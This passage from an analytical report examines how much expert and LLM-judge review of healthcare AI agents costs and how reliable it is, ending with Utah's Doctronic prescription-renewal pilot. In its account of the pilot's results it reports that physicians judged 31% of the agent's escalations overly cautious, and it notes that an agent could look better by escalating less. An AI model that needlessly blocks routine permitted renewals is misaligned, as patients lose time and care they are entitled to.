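Review time depends heavily on what the reviewer has to do. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an agent that sorts readings from patients' home monitors by urgency. Clinicians who judged the same readings received a ready-made summary and only had to choose one of four urgency levels. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an agent that turns recorded consultations into updates to a patient's chart. Clinicians in that study had much more to do. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the agent's output and wrote a rubric.

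In GDPval, OpenAI's study of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues used monitoring software to time experts as they graded finished work. *MAADBench* (2026) compares the effort behind several collections of agent logs, including one called Who&When, for which three experts spent a total of 84.3 hours on 184 logs. Here are the times, all priced at $100 an hour to make them comparable:

| Work | Time per case | Cost at $100 an hour |
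|---|---|---|
| Choosing an urgency level from a summary (*From Days to Minutes*) | 7–28 seconds | $0.19–0.78 |
| Comparing outputs and writing a rubric (Shah and colleagues) | 18 minutes | $30 |
| Finding the decisive error, three experts together (Who&When) | 27 minutes | $46 |
| Marking every error, one annotator (Deshpande and colleagues) | 30–40 minutes | $50–67 |
| Grading finished professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 109 minutes | $182 |
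| Marking every error, with four checks (Deshpande and colleagues) | 110–120 minutes | $183–200 |

The review in the first row costs so little because someone else had already gathered the information. A vendor could quote a similar figure for "human review" of its agent even if its reviewers never opened the log.

The $100 rate used to price US clinicians' time comes from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a companion to Shah's paper. Other studies paid less. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) paid Japanese physicians about 11,000 yen per case (roughly $70 at 155 yen to the dollar), with an hour of work planned for each. *Enabling Doctor-Centric Medical AI with LLMs through Workflow-Aligned Tasks and Benchmarks* (2025) paid mid-level medical evaluators 165 yuan an hour and senior ones 250 (about $24 and $36 at seven yuan to the dollar). Deshpande's annotators received $12.66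 per log, or $19–25 an hour.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the 109 minutes of expert time cost $86, or about $47 an hour, based on median US wages for each occupation. They warn that the market rate for such experienced people is probably higher.

### Work before the first review

Lau and colleagues needed 172 bankers and over 5,700 hours to produce 100 tasks, or about 57 hours per task. Before starting, each banker needed two years' experience and had to pass a test and complete a day of training on rubrics. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) took about 1,200 hours to prepare 120 financial tasks in 20 sets of six, or about ten hours per task. This included removing personal details from real cases and writing reference answers.

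An audit of an agent already in use should need much less preparation because the cases exist. One rubric can cover nearly all of them if the job is as repetitive as renewing prescriptions.

Expert review also needs labelling software, which is easy to leave out of a budget. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports that every study of why agents fail builds its own labelling tool and then discards it. Programs that record agents' logs rarely let reviewers score them, and general labelling programs don't treat a tool call as a separate step. *Annotrace* offers a shared tool that handles six log formats. *OSReward* (2026), a test of software that grades computer-using agents, used a website built specifically for its labelling. The labelling took about 800 hours, with three people judging each run and two senior reviewers resolving disagreements.

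Some teams have a language model draft the labels first. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents, with over 63,000 steps, and calls labelling them by hand alone "prohibitively expensive". At 35 minutes a run, two reviewers would need about 2,090 hours in total. Instead, two people checked each of the model's drafts against the complete log. This is a sensible compromise, but reviewers who start from a draft may miss the same errors as the model.

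### A budget for 300 cases

Suppose a clinic group wants to audit 300 cases handled by its renewal agent. Two reviewers score every case, and a third scores the cases they disagree on. The budget below is based on 30 minutes per review and disagreements on 60 cases. Pharmacists and doctors cost $100 an hour, programmers and analysts $75, and a coordinator $50.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
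| Writing and piloting the rubric | 40 | $4,000 |
| Training three reviewers for a day | 24 | $2,400 |
| Two reviews of 300 cases | 300 | $30,000 |
| Third review of 60 cases | 30 | $3,000 |
| Recruiting and coordinating reviewers | 60 | $3,000 |
| Setting up the software and logs | 40 | $3,000 |
| Analysing the scores and writing the report | 40 | $3,000 |
| Total | 534 | $48,400 |

That is about $161 per case. The time per review matters most:

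| Minutes per review | Hours for all 660 reviews | Total cost of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | $26,400 |
| 30 | 330 | $48,400 |
| 109, as in GDPval | 1,199 | $135,300 |

Ten minutes might be enough to review a simple renewal with a clean log. Reviewing the work of an agent that builds merger models would be closer to the last row. It makes sense to time reviewers on the practice cases before setting the budget.

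The number of third reviews is also uncertain. Lau's bankers disagreed on about 15% of individual criteria. If the clinic's reviewers disagreed at the same rate on each of seven checklist items, independently of the other items, about 69% of cases would contain at least one disagreement. Third reviews would then cost around $10,400 instead of $3,000, unless the third reviewer read only the disputed items. The budget uses a rate of 20% of cases because most of the renewal items are matters of fact.

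Reviewers would disagree far more often if asked where an agent first went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students picked the step that caused each run to fail. Pairs of students chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. When two reviewers disagree, a third might well choose a different step from either of them.

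Repeating the audit after changing the model would cost about $39,000 if the same reviewers return and the rubric and software still work. One audit and three repeats in a year would cost $165,400. Shah's team avoided this recurring cost by having clinicians write the rubrics once and using software to apply them to each of seven versions, for about $3,600 in computing per version.

### A user study of 350 people

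For comparison, here is a budget for testing whether 350 patients understand the agent's messages and trust it appropriately. Each patient spends an hour with a researcher, and two people later score a recording of the patient explaining the dose.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Paying 350 patients $30 each | $10,500 |
| Recruiting them through clinics, at $20 each | $7,000 |
| One hour of a researcher's time per patient, at $50 | $17,500 |
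| Scoring the recordings, 70 hours at $50 | $3,500 |
| Design and ethics approval, 80 hours at $75 | $6,000 |
| Analysis and report, 60 hours at $75 | $4,500 |
| Total | $49,000 |

The user study's total cost is almost the same as the audit's. Patients' time costs less than pharmacists', but finding patients and sitting with them is expensive. An online version with panel members at $14 each, including the platform's fee, would cost about $18,900, but most of the panel members would never have taken lisinopril.

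A clinic group with $50,000 would have to choose between the audit and the study with real patients. Running both at half the size would still cost about $62,000, because the fixed costs stay the same.

### Problems that a bigger budget doesn't solve

Some experts are scarce. If a doctor could check one answer in five minutes, checking the answers to every question in the Rwandan estimate would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 doctors working full time. Checking a tenth of them would still take about 63 doctors. Richer countries have more doctors, but reading logs would still take time away from their patients.

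Reviewers also get tired. *From Passive to Proactive* (2025), a study of AI agents that interview patients before an appointment, showed physicians only five of the 20 turns in each conversation, along with the final notes, partly to keep them focused. This makes reviewing less tiring but hides most of the conversation. A serious mistake at one random turn would have a 75% chance of falling outside those five. Nine physicians rated each conversation, but adding more wouldn't help catch such a mistake if they all saw the same turns.

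Expert review is also slow. Shah's 20 clinicians worked a total of 919 hours over five months, including training, or about two hours a week each. At that pace, two reviewers with 150 hours of work each would take about 75 weeks to finish the renewal audit. Ten reviewers could finish in 15 weeks, but training would cost $8,800 instead of $2,400, and there would be more individual standards to reconcile. The company might also replace the model before the audit is finished, in which case the results would describe an agent the clinic no longer uses.

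### Cost compared with the human service and the harm

At the study's fees, having senior nurses answer Rwanda's 14.4 million questions a year would cost about $55 million, and having GPs answer them would cost $78 million. Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that these fees probably overstate normal pay. Even so, checking every answer at a tenth of the reviewers' fee, or $13 million a year, would cost much less than having clinicians answer every question. At the full fee of $9.17 per answer, checking would cost more.

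GDPval shows how much of an AI system's price advantage can disappear when professionals check all its work. Its tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361. Using GPT-5 without review would cut that cost by a factor of 474. If a professional reviewed each result and redid the work whenever it was worse than a human's, the cost would fall by a factor of only 1.18, a saving of about 15%. A newer model's work would need redoing less often, but because each review costs $86, even a perfect model could cut the cost by a factor of at most about 4.2.

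An audit is cheaper because it covers only a sample. Suppose a pharmacist takes three minutes to renew a prescription, which costs $5 at $100 an hour. If the clinic group's agent handles 100,000 renewals a year, the $48,400 audit adds 48 cents to each. For a single clinic with 5,000 renewals, it adds $9.68, so keeping the pharmacist would be cheaper. Several small clinics that use the same agent could share an audit, though each should check some of its own cases, because their records and drug lists may differ.

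An audit's cost can also be compared with the harm it could prevent. The fund the agent recommended to the retiree would leave him about $9,000 worse off after five years. If the agent gave the same advice to six people like him, together they would lose more than the whole audit costs.

Suppose the renewal agent skips the interaction check in 5% of its 100,000 renewals a year, and one in 1,000 skipped checks puts a patient in hospital at a cost of $15,000. That would lead to five hospital stays a year, costing $75,000 in total, not counting the harm to the patients. A random sample of 300 renewals would almost certainly include none of those five patients, but it would include about 15 skipped checks, so reviewers could find the fault without waiting for someone to be harmed.

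## Deciding how many cases people must review

A sample of 300 renewals is enough to find a fault as common as the skipped interaction check, but it would probably miss one that affects one case in 1,000. The number of cases people must review depends on how rare a failure they need to rule out and how much of the work they can safely leave to an LLM judge, which costs cents per case instead of dollars.

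### When reviewers find nothing wrong

Suppose pharmacists review 250 randomly chosen renewals and find no serious error. The agent may still make serious errors that didn't happen to be in the sample. If a share p of all renewals fail, the chance that n random renewals are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible failure rate is the one at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

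(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 250 cases with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. After 1,250 such cases, it could be as high as 0.24%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply this rule to reports of keyhole operations with no major complications. In published series where no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

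The same formula gives the chance of seeing a failure of known frequency:

| Cases reviewed | Highest plausible failure rate if all are clean | Chance of seeing any failure if 1 case in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

In the clinic group's budget, two half-hour reviews cost $100 per case. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases with no failures and cost $300,000, which few clinics could pay. If reviewers find failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two, where n is the number of cases reviewed. A single serious error in 250 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as 1.9%.

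The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, 250 clean reviews rule out rates above 1.5%, not 1.2%. It also assumes that failures occur independently. If one clinic's drug list is out of date, the errors will cluster there, and a sample with few of that clinic's patients could easily look clean.

### Random cases and risky cases

Reviewers can find rare failures faster by looking where failures are likely. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 100 of its 100,000 renewals a year. Sixty of the errors affect the 5,000 renewals for patients who have kidney disease or take another drug that raises potassium. The other 40 are scattered among the remaining 95,000. A sample of 300 has very different chances of containing an error depending on where it comes from:

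| Source of the 300 cases | Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| All renewals | 0.1% | 26% |
| High-risk patients | 1.2% | 97% |
| All other patients | 0.04% | 12% |

The high-risk sample is much better at finding errors, but it overstates the agent's overall failure rate twelvefold. It also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. A pharmacist worried about potassium might not list patients whose tablets have changed strength, even though "Keep taking it as usual" could mislead them. A random sample can include errors of any kind, though it will usually miss the rare ones.

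An audit needs both high-risk and other cases. If the evaluator draws cases at random within each group, weighting the results by group size gives an overall failure rate. Suppose 5% of renewals are high-risk, and reviewers find two failures in 150 of these and none in 150 others. The best estimate of the overall rate is 0.05 × 1.33%, or about 0.07%. But finding no failures in 150 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2% among the other patients, so the overall rate could also be about 2%. Hand-picking odd-looking cases may turn up more errors, but the results can't be weighted to give a rate for the whole service.

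### Five judges and six doctors

A language model judge could score all 100,000 renewals, so sample size would no longer matter if its verdicts matched the experts'. Williams and colleagues tested this kind of agreement on the answers to Rwandan health workers' questions. Five language models and six GPs with three to five years' experience scored the same answers. The models received the GPs' 11-item rubric and four examples of human scores. A judge counted as equivalent to the GPs on a criterion if its expected score was at least 95% likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale.

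The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, was equivalent on only four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight, so an AI service could pass or fail depending on which judge its developer chose. The researchers also combined the judges into juries. A weighted average of three models was equivalent on five criteria, while a simple average of all five models was equivalent on one. The researchers chose the weights to fit the same doctors' scores, so the weighted jury might do worse on new cases.

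The doctors saw demographic bias in some of the roughly 3,000 answers, but no judge detected any, and the judges gave nearly all the answers perfect scores on this criterion. Because every judge missed the bias, combining their scores in a jury can't correct the error.

Agreement between individual scorers, measured by kappa, was also low:

| Scorers compared | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two doctors | 0.32 |
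| A judge and a doctor | 0.22 |
| Two different judges | 0.53 |
| The same judge, run again | 0.90 |

The judges agreed with one another more than with the doctors, so a second judge's agreement with the first is weak evidence that their verdict is right.

The doctors were not an ideal standard either. Their kappa of 0.32 comes from scores they had already discussed, so their first opinions probably differed more. They also favoured fellow clinicians' answers, which had 2.65 times the odds of a higher rating. The highest figure for a judge rating its own model family was 1.66, for Gemini. The doctors' preference is presumably relative to how the judges rated the same answers, since all five answering models had outscored the clinicians in the original study. It could be loyalty to colleagues, or the doctors may have recognised local knowledge that the judges missed. Williams and colleagues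 point out that distinguishing the two would require an independent definition of a correct answer.

The judges had a different weakness in that they favored long answers. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher rating were 3.38 times as high from Gemini and 2.57 times as high from Claude, compared with 1.20 times from the doctors. The gap between most judges and the doctors was wider in Kinyarwanda than in English, although this comparison used only 108 questions.

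Williams and colleagues used a simple prompt and did not try to improve it. A newer model with Rwandan clinical guidelines in its prompt might do much better. Williams and colleagues think that juries may already be good enough to screen out grossly unsuitable models, but that it is too early to do without human experts.

### Why judges do better on procedure

Wu and colleagues got a much more encouraging result when they validated the judge in ClawTrack, their benchmark for agents. Three experts scored 50 turns, sampled from 25 tasks, on the four qualities the judge uses, such as efficiency and checking results, which gave 200 pairs of scores. The judge's kappa with the experts' average was 0.851, close to the 0.874 among the experts. When the judge and experts disagreed, they were within one step of each other on the scale 87% of the time.

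The questions are probably part of the explanation. A reviewer can see in the log whether an agent read the right file, but judging whether an answer suits a Rwandan village depends on knowledge that may not be in the text. Wu and colleagues' rubrics were also more specific, describing what each score means for each task. For example, in one finance task, an agent that reads all three files in a single call gets a top score for efficiency, and one that reads them line by line gets a bottom score. The judges in Rwanda applied the same general criteria to every question.

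The comparison was also easier for Wu's judge. The experts practised on five turns first, and the judge was compared only with their average, which is steadier than one doctor's opinion. Because of these differences, the scores of 0.851 and 0.22 don't show that one judge is four times as good as the other. The ClawTrack sample was also small, and none of the benchmark's eight fields is healthcare.

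LLM judges can do well in medicine when the task is narrow. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 1,285 real exchanges between surgical patients and a Mayo Clinic chatbot. The judge received approved clinical guidance and followed a decision tree to determine first whether the question was within the chatbot's scope, then whether the chatbot had handled it properly. Its kappa with the physicians' consensus was 0.852. It rejected 50 good in-scope answers, half of them for being incomplete or not specific enough.

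Agreement can depend on the criterion within a single study. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to questions about eye problems, a judge's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.79 for accuracy but 0.44 for completeness. The kappa between two human doctors was only 0.57 for completeness. An evaluator who validated the judge on accuracy alone would trust its completeness ratings too much.

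*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six openly available models with experts on German hospital documents. Adding detailed rules to the prompt made the models' ratings less accurate, while adding worked examples helped most of the models. Replacing the experts with one of the better-aligned models changed 57.2% of the ratings. In a separate test of error detection, the model that caught the most still missed 10% of the major and critical errors and raised many false alarms. Combining models into a jury brought no measurable benefit.

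Pakull's team tested no closed models, so the leading commercial ones might have done better. The team's results still suggest that an evaluator should test a judge on the actual rubric, language and type of document before relying on it.

### Using people to correct the judge

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) uses an LLM judge to assist human reviewers instead of replacing them. The judge scores every case, people then score a random subset, and Kim uses the human scores to correct the judge. Many evaluators already collect human scores to validate a judge, but then discard them and report the judge's results.

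Suppose an automated judge passes 96% of 2,000 prescription renewals. Pharmacists review a random 100 of them and pass 91, while the judge passed 95 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on that sample was four points too high, so the simplest corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 96% − 4%, or 92%. Because the cases were chosen at random, this correction is right on average no matter how poor the judge is, though a poor judge saves less human work.

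To work out how many human reviews the study needs, start with n\*, the number it would need without a judge. An n\* of 200 gives a pass rate of about 90% a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The judge scores N cases, and people review a share π of them. R² is the share of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores can predict, and σ² is the variance of the human scores. The two-stage study matches the precision of n\* human reviews when:

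σ²/n\* ≈ (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ² × (1 − R²)]

The left side is the variance of an average of n\* human scores. On the right, the first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people scored all N cases. The second is the uncertainty added by relying on the judge, which shrinks if the judge predicts human scores better or if people review more cases.

If people review n cases, π is n/N and (1 − π)/π is N/n − 1. Dividing both sides by σ² and multiplying by N gives:

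N/n\* = 1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)

Solving for n:

n = N(1 − R²) / ((1 − R²) + N/n\* − 1)

With n\* = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.7, this is 600 / 9.3, so 65 human reviews are enough. In the Rwandan study, a human review cost $9.17 and the most expensive judge cost $0.118 per answer. Scoring 2,000 answers with that judge would cost $236, and the human reviews would come on top:

| R² | Human reviews | Total cost |
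|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | $438 |
| 0.7 | 65 | $832 |
| 0.5 | 106 | $1,208 |
| 0.3 | 145 | $1,566 |
| 0.1 | 182 | $1,905 |
| No judge | 200 | $1,834 |

At an R² of 0.7, using the judge cuts the cost by more than half. The break-even point is an R² of about 0.14, and at 0.1 the judge costs more than it saves.

Scoring more cases with the judge soon stops reducing the number that people must review. However large N becomes, people must review at least n\* × (1 − R²) cases, which is 60 in the example with an R² of 0.7. At these prices, the cheapest design would have the judge score only about 950 answers and people review 71, for about $763. Judging an agent would cost more than judging a short answer because the judge must read the agent's log. Wu's judge read about 51,000 tokens per run.

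### How good the judge has to be

A judge can agree with the pharmacists most of the time and still have an R² of zero. If 95% of renewals are sound, a judge that passes every renewal agrees with the pharmacists 95% of the time, but its scores don't help predict which renewals are sound. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that how many human reviews a judge can save depends on the correlation between its scores and the true ones, not on how often they match.

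R² is the square of that correlation. Wu's judge had a correlation of 0.912 with the experts' average, for an R² of about 0.83. Collaco's counts give about 0.70. The judges in Rwanda had an average rank correlation of only 0.24 with individual doctors. If the scores followed a bell curve, the R² would be roughly 0.14, which is at the break-even point.

R² also falls when failures are rare, even if the judge is just as good at recognising them. Physicians found that the Mayo Clinic chatbot had handled 28% of the exchanges wrongly. The judge caught 322 of those 357 errors (90%) and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 good responses (5%). Here is what a judge with the same error rates would contribute if the agent failed less often, again with n\* = 200 and N = 2,000:

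| Share of cases that fail | R² | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.70 | 65 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 127 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 198 |

When only one case in 1,000 fails, nearly everything the judge flags is a false alarm, so its scores are almost useless for estimating the true failure rate. The judge saves reviewers the most work on mediocre agents and the least on very good ones.

Dorner and colleagues found that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its scores can reduce the number of human reviews needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. An agent that handles 999 out of 1,000 renewals properly is more accurate than any judge described here, so a clinic shouldn't expect to cut its reviews by more than half.

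Other statistical work also finds that some human review is necessary. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that correcting a judge's bias requires a set of human-labelled cases, and that a corrected judge is more precise than people alone only under some conditions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that sampling of human feedback must continue even when the judge is highly accurate, because no judge perfectly reproduces individual people's preferences.

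The evaluator also has to know R² before the study starts, which usually means running a pilot. If the pilot suggests 0.7 but the true value is 0.4, the 65 reviews give only the precision of about 106 ordinary reviews, not the intended 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. Planning for 0.4 would take 125 reviews, still well below 200.

### Sending people where the judge is weak

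A judge may be reliable on some cases and poor on others, and people should review more of the cases where it is poor. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 cases and n\* = 200. The judge's R² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The design with the fewest reviews has people review 33 cases from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Reviewing 150 from the first group and 45 from the second is equally precise but takes 195 reviews.

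That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because few evaluators would concentrate on the group the judge handles best. Reviewing the same share of both groups would take about 102 cases, only eight more than the better split. Across the designs Kim compared, the better split saved at most 12.9% compared with equal shares, and barely 2% when the two R² values were 0.6 and 0.3.

If human scores vary equally in both groups, the best share of cases to review in each group is proportional to √(1 − R²). In the example, people should review cases in the second group at nearly twice the rate of the first. A clinic could have pharmacists review a larger share of renewals for patients on several drugs if a pilot shows that the judge is less accurate on those cases. When the judge is about equally accurate in all groups, a single random sample is simpler and almost as efficient.

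### When the human scores are wrong

Kim's method treats the human scores as the standard, so it corrects the judge's scores towards the reviewers' even when the reviewers are wrong. If pharmacists tend to overlook outdated drug lists and the judge notices that the lists are outdated, the correction will remove the judge's better verdicts from the estimate. The Rwandan doctors' preference for clinicians' answers would also carry over into the estimate.

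Kim acknowledges that the method doesn't deal with unreliable reviewers, and it currently allows only one reviewer per case. Two pharmacists could agree on a score for each case before the correction is applied, but this doubles the cost of every human review. The judge then saves more money for each review it replaces. When a judge and a reviewer disagree about something recorded in the log, such as which drug list the agent used, it makes sense to check the log before treating the human score as correct.

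Neither checking the log nor collecting more judge scores can settle a matter of opinion, such as the psychiatrists' dispute over whether an AI must identify itself.

### Finding the dangerous cases

The two-stage design is meant to estimate an average, not to find every dangerous case. If people review 65 of 2,000 renewals, any given dangerous renewal has about a 3% chance of being in the sample. The study could therefore correctly report that 92% of renewals were sound even if no reviewer had read the renewal that put a patient in hospital.

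Collaco and colleagues suggest using the judge to screen large numbers of exchanges and pass uncertain or potentially unsafe ones to physicians. Suppose a judge with the same error rates as theirs screens the clinic group's 100,000 renewals, of which 100 contain a serious error. It would flag about 5,470 renewals, including 90 of the 100 with errors. About one in 61 flagged renewals would contain a serious error, compared with one in 1,000 overall, so pharmacists would find errors much faster. Reading every flagged renewal would still cost about $547,000 at $100 each.

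The other ten errors would be among some 94,500 renewals that the judge had passed. Pharmacists would have to read about 9,450 of those for each error they found. Pakull and colleagues likewise point out that when judges sort cases for human review, the errors they miss go undetected unless people also check the cases they passed. These error rates may not carry over to a renewal agent. Ghafouri's judges were much better at catching deleted checks than misquoted values, so the missed errors could be mostly of one kind.

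If the clinic group could review 300 renewals, it could take 150 at random from the whole year, 75 from high-risk patients and 75 from the renewals the judge flagged. The group would use the random 150 to correct the judge's average and, if none had a serious error, to rule out a serious error rate above 2%. At the rates assumed here, the three samples together would have about a 90% chance of including at least one serious error, compared with 26% for 300 renewals chosen at random.

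## Auditing an agent that is already in use

Reviewing old logs puts no patients at risk, but once an agent is in use, patients may take medication it prescribed before anyone has reviewed the case. Someone has to decide whether a doctor reviews each case before the agent acts, soon afterwards, or only if the case is sampled. Utah's pilot with Doctronic, whose agent renews prescriptions, is a well-documented example of moving from each of these arrangements to the next.

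Utah's Legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that regulates a field can together suspend state rules for one company for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Doctronic's agent went live in January 2026.

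A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The agent looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Its list of about 190 drugs includes both lisinopril and a tablet that combines lisinopril with a diuretic, so the agent could in principle confuse the two.

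### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the amount of review as the agent handles more patients:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of eligible requests approved unchanged; agreement between physician and agent; orders that reach the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
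| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | All of these, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

In the first two phases, physicians judge four things about each case:

- whether the decision was clinically appropriate
- whether the agent took an accurate medication history
- how well it screened for drug interactions
- the quality of its symptom assessment and reasoning

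This list is sensible because it covers the agent's steps as well as its decision. But the headings are broad, and two physicians could easily disagree about what counts as effective screening. The agreement also sets no passing scores, and it isn't always clear whether a higher number is better. A rising approval rate could mean that the agent has improved or that it has become less thorough. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Yet an agent that escalates less would probably look better on both approval rate and time to renewal.

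The satisfaction survey, a Net Promoter Score, does not begin until phase three, after 1,250 patients have used the service. No phase tests whether patients understand how to take their tablets. A researcher could phone 30 patients for half an hour each during phase one, which would take only 15 hours.

Phase three has a different weakness. Because it sets the number of reviews as a percentage of renewals, a small service gets very few. At 100 renewals a month, physicians would read five to ten. If the agent skipped the interaction check in 5% of renewals, ten reviews would have only a 40% chance of including at least one of those cases. At 10,000 renewals a month, physicians would read at least 500 and almost certainly see the fault. A minimum of 60 reviews a month would raise the small service's chance to about 95%, but physicians would then read more than half of its renewals.

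### An amendment and some conflicting accounts

Press accounts don't all match the agreement. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes physician review for the first 250 patients, as the agreement does. But Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then 10% of later renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports a 10% sample for phase two.

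An amendment is part of the explanation. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately, once the agent has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. The FAQ doesn't mention cutting phase two to a 10% sample, and in April 2026 the state was still describing phase two as clinician review soon after each prescription. The 10% figure may therefore be a mistake, or a plan that isn't in the published terms.

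The amendment makes the review much more informative. Suppose one renewal in 25 is for a blood thinner. Under the original terms, physicians might have seen about ten of these before full review ended for the whole service. Ten renewals without a serious error are compatible with a serious error rate of up to 26%, while 250 lower that limit to 1.2%. Rarely used groups, where a doctor's check is most useful, will also stay under full review for longer.

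With nine drug groups, physicians would read 2,250 renewals instead of 250 before the prescriptions are issued. At ten minutes each, that would take 375 hours instead of about 42. Even then, a group's results can hide differences between its drugs. If most of the 250 heart prescriptions are for statins, physicians would learn little about how the agent handles lisinopril.

### The first five months

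Utah published results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest, which a second physician reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

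For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with the agent in 655 + 193 = 848 cases, or about 85%. This is lower than the 91% in the headlines because that figure leaves out the escalations. The two kinds of disagreement differ in severity, since an unnecessary escalation takes some of a patient's time, while an unsafe renewal could put her in hospital.

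Neither article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The margin of error for the 91% depends on that number. With 200 requests, the agent would have recommended 144 renewals, and the margin would be about five percentage points. With 1,000 requests, it would be about two points.

The evidence about serious errors is equally hard to assess without the number of renewals. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement, and none was above "minor-to-moderate". If there were still no serious errors after 144 recommended renewals, the upper limit on the serious error rate under the 3/n rule would be 2.1%. After 720, it would be 0.4%.

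The lack of incidents is also weaker evidence of the agent's reliability than it seems, because a physician had to approve every renewal before the pharmacy received it. An agent that made mistakes fairly often could have an equally clean record if the physicians caught them.

The audit also did not compare the agent with ordinary care, which makes the 91% harder to interpret. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) notes that clinics often process renewals in a queue, where a covering clinician may barely look at recent results. If Doctronic's reviewers had also read a few hundred clinic renewals, without knowing which renewals came from the agent, they might have wanted more information for 9% of the clinic ones too, or for 20%.

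### Why a second look could only help the agent

The rise from 91% to 97% was guaranteed to go in that direction, because only cases in which the first physician had objected went to a second one:

final agreement = first agreement + (1 − first agreement) × share of objections overruled

Here the result is 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.67, or about 0.97. The added term can't be negative, so this calculation can never lower the figure. The dental software study had the same flaw.

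Agreement could rise a lot even if the second review added no information. If physicians objected to 9% of renewals at random, a second physician would approve 91% of the disputed cases, and agreement would rise from 91% to about 99%. If both physicians had to approve every renewal, agreement would instead fall to 83%.

Real objections aren't random, and a second review is useful for finding first physicians who were too strict, as some probably were. But others were probably too lenient, and nobody reread the first physicians' approvals. If second physicians had read every approval and objected to 5%, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the recommended renewals.

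In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* states that physicians agree with the agent as often as with each other. The published percentages can't establish this, because the second physicians saw only disputed cases, in which they sided with the first physician about a third of the time. To measure agreement between physicians, the state would need two of them to read the same random sample, including cases that the first one approved.

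For the same reason, anyone setting a target has to specify which figure it applies to. Some of Utah's newer pilots must reach 95% agreement before moving to lighter review. Doctronic's 97% figure would meet that target, but its 91% figure would not.

### What the reviewing physicians could see

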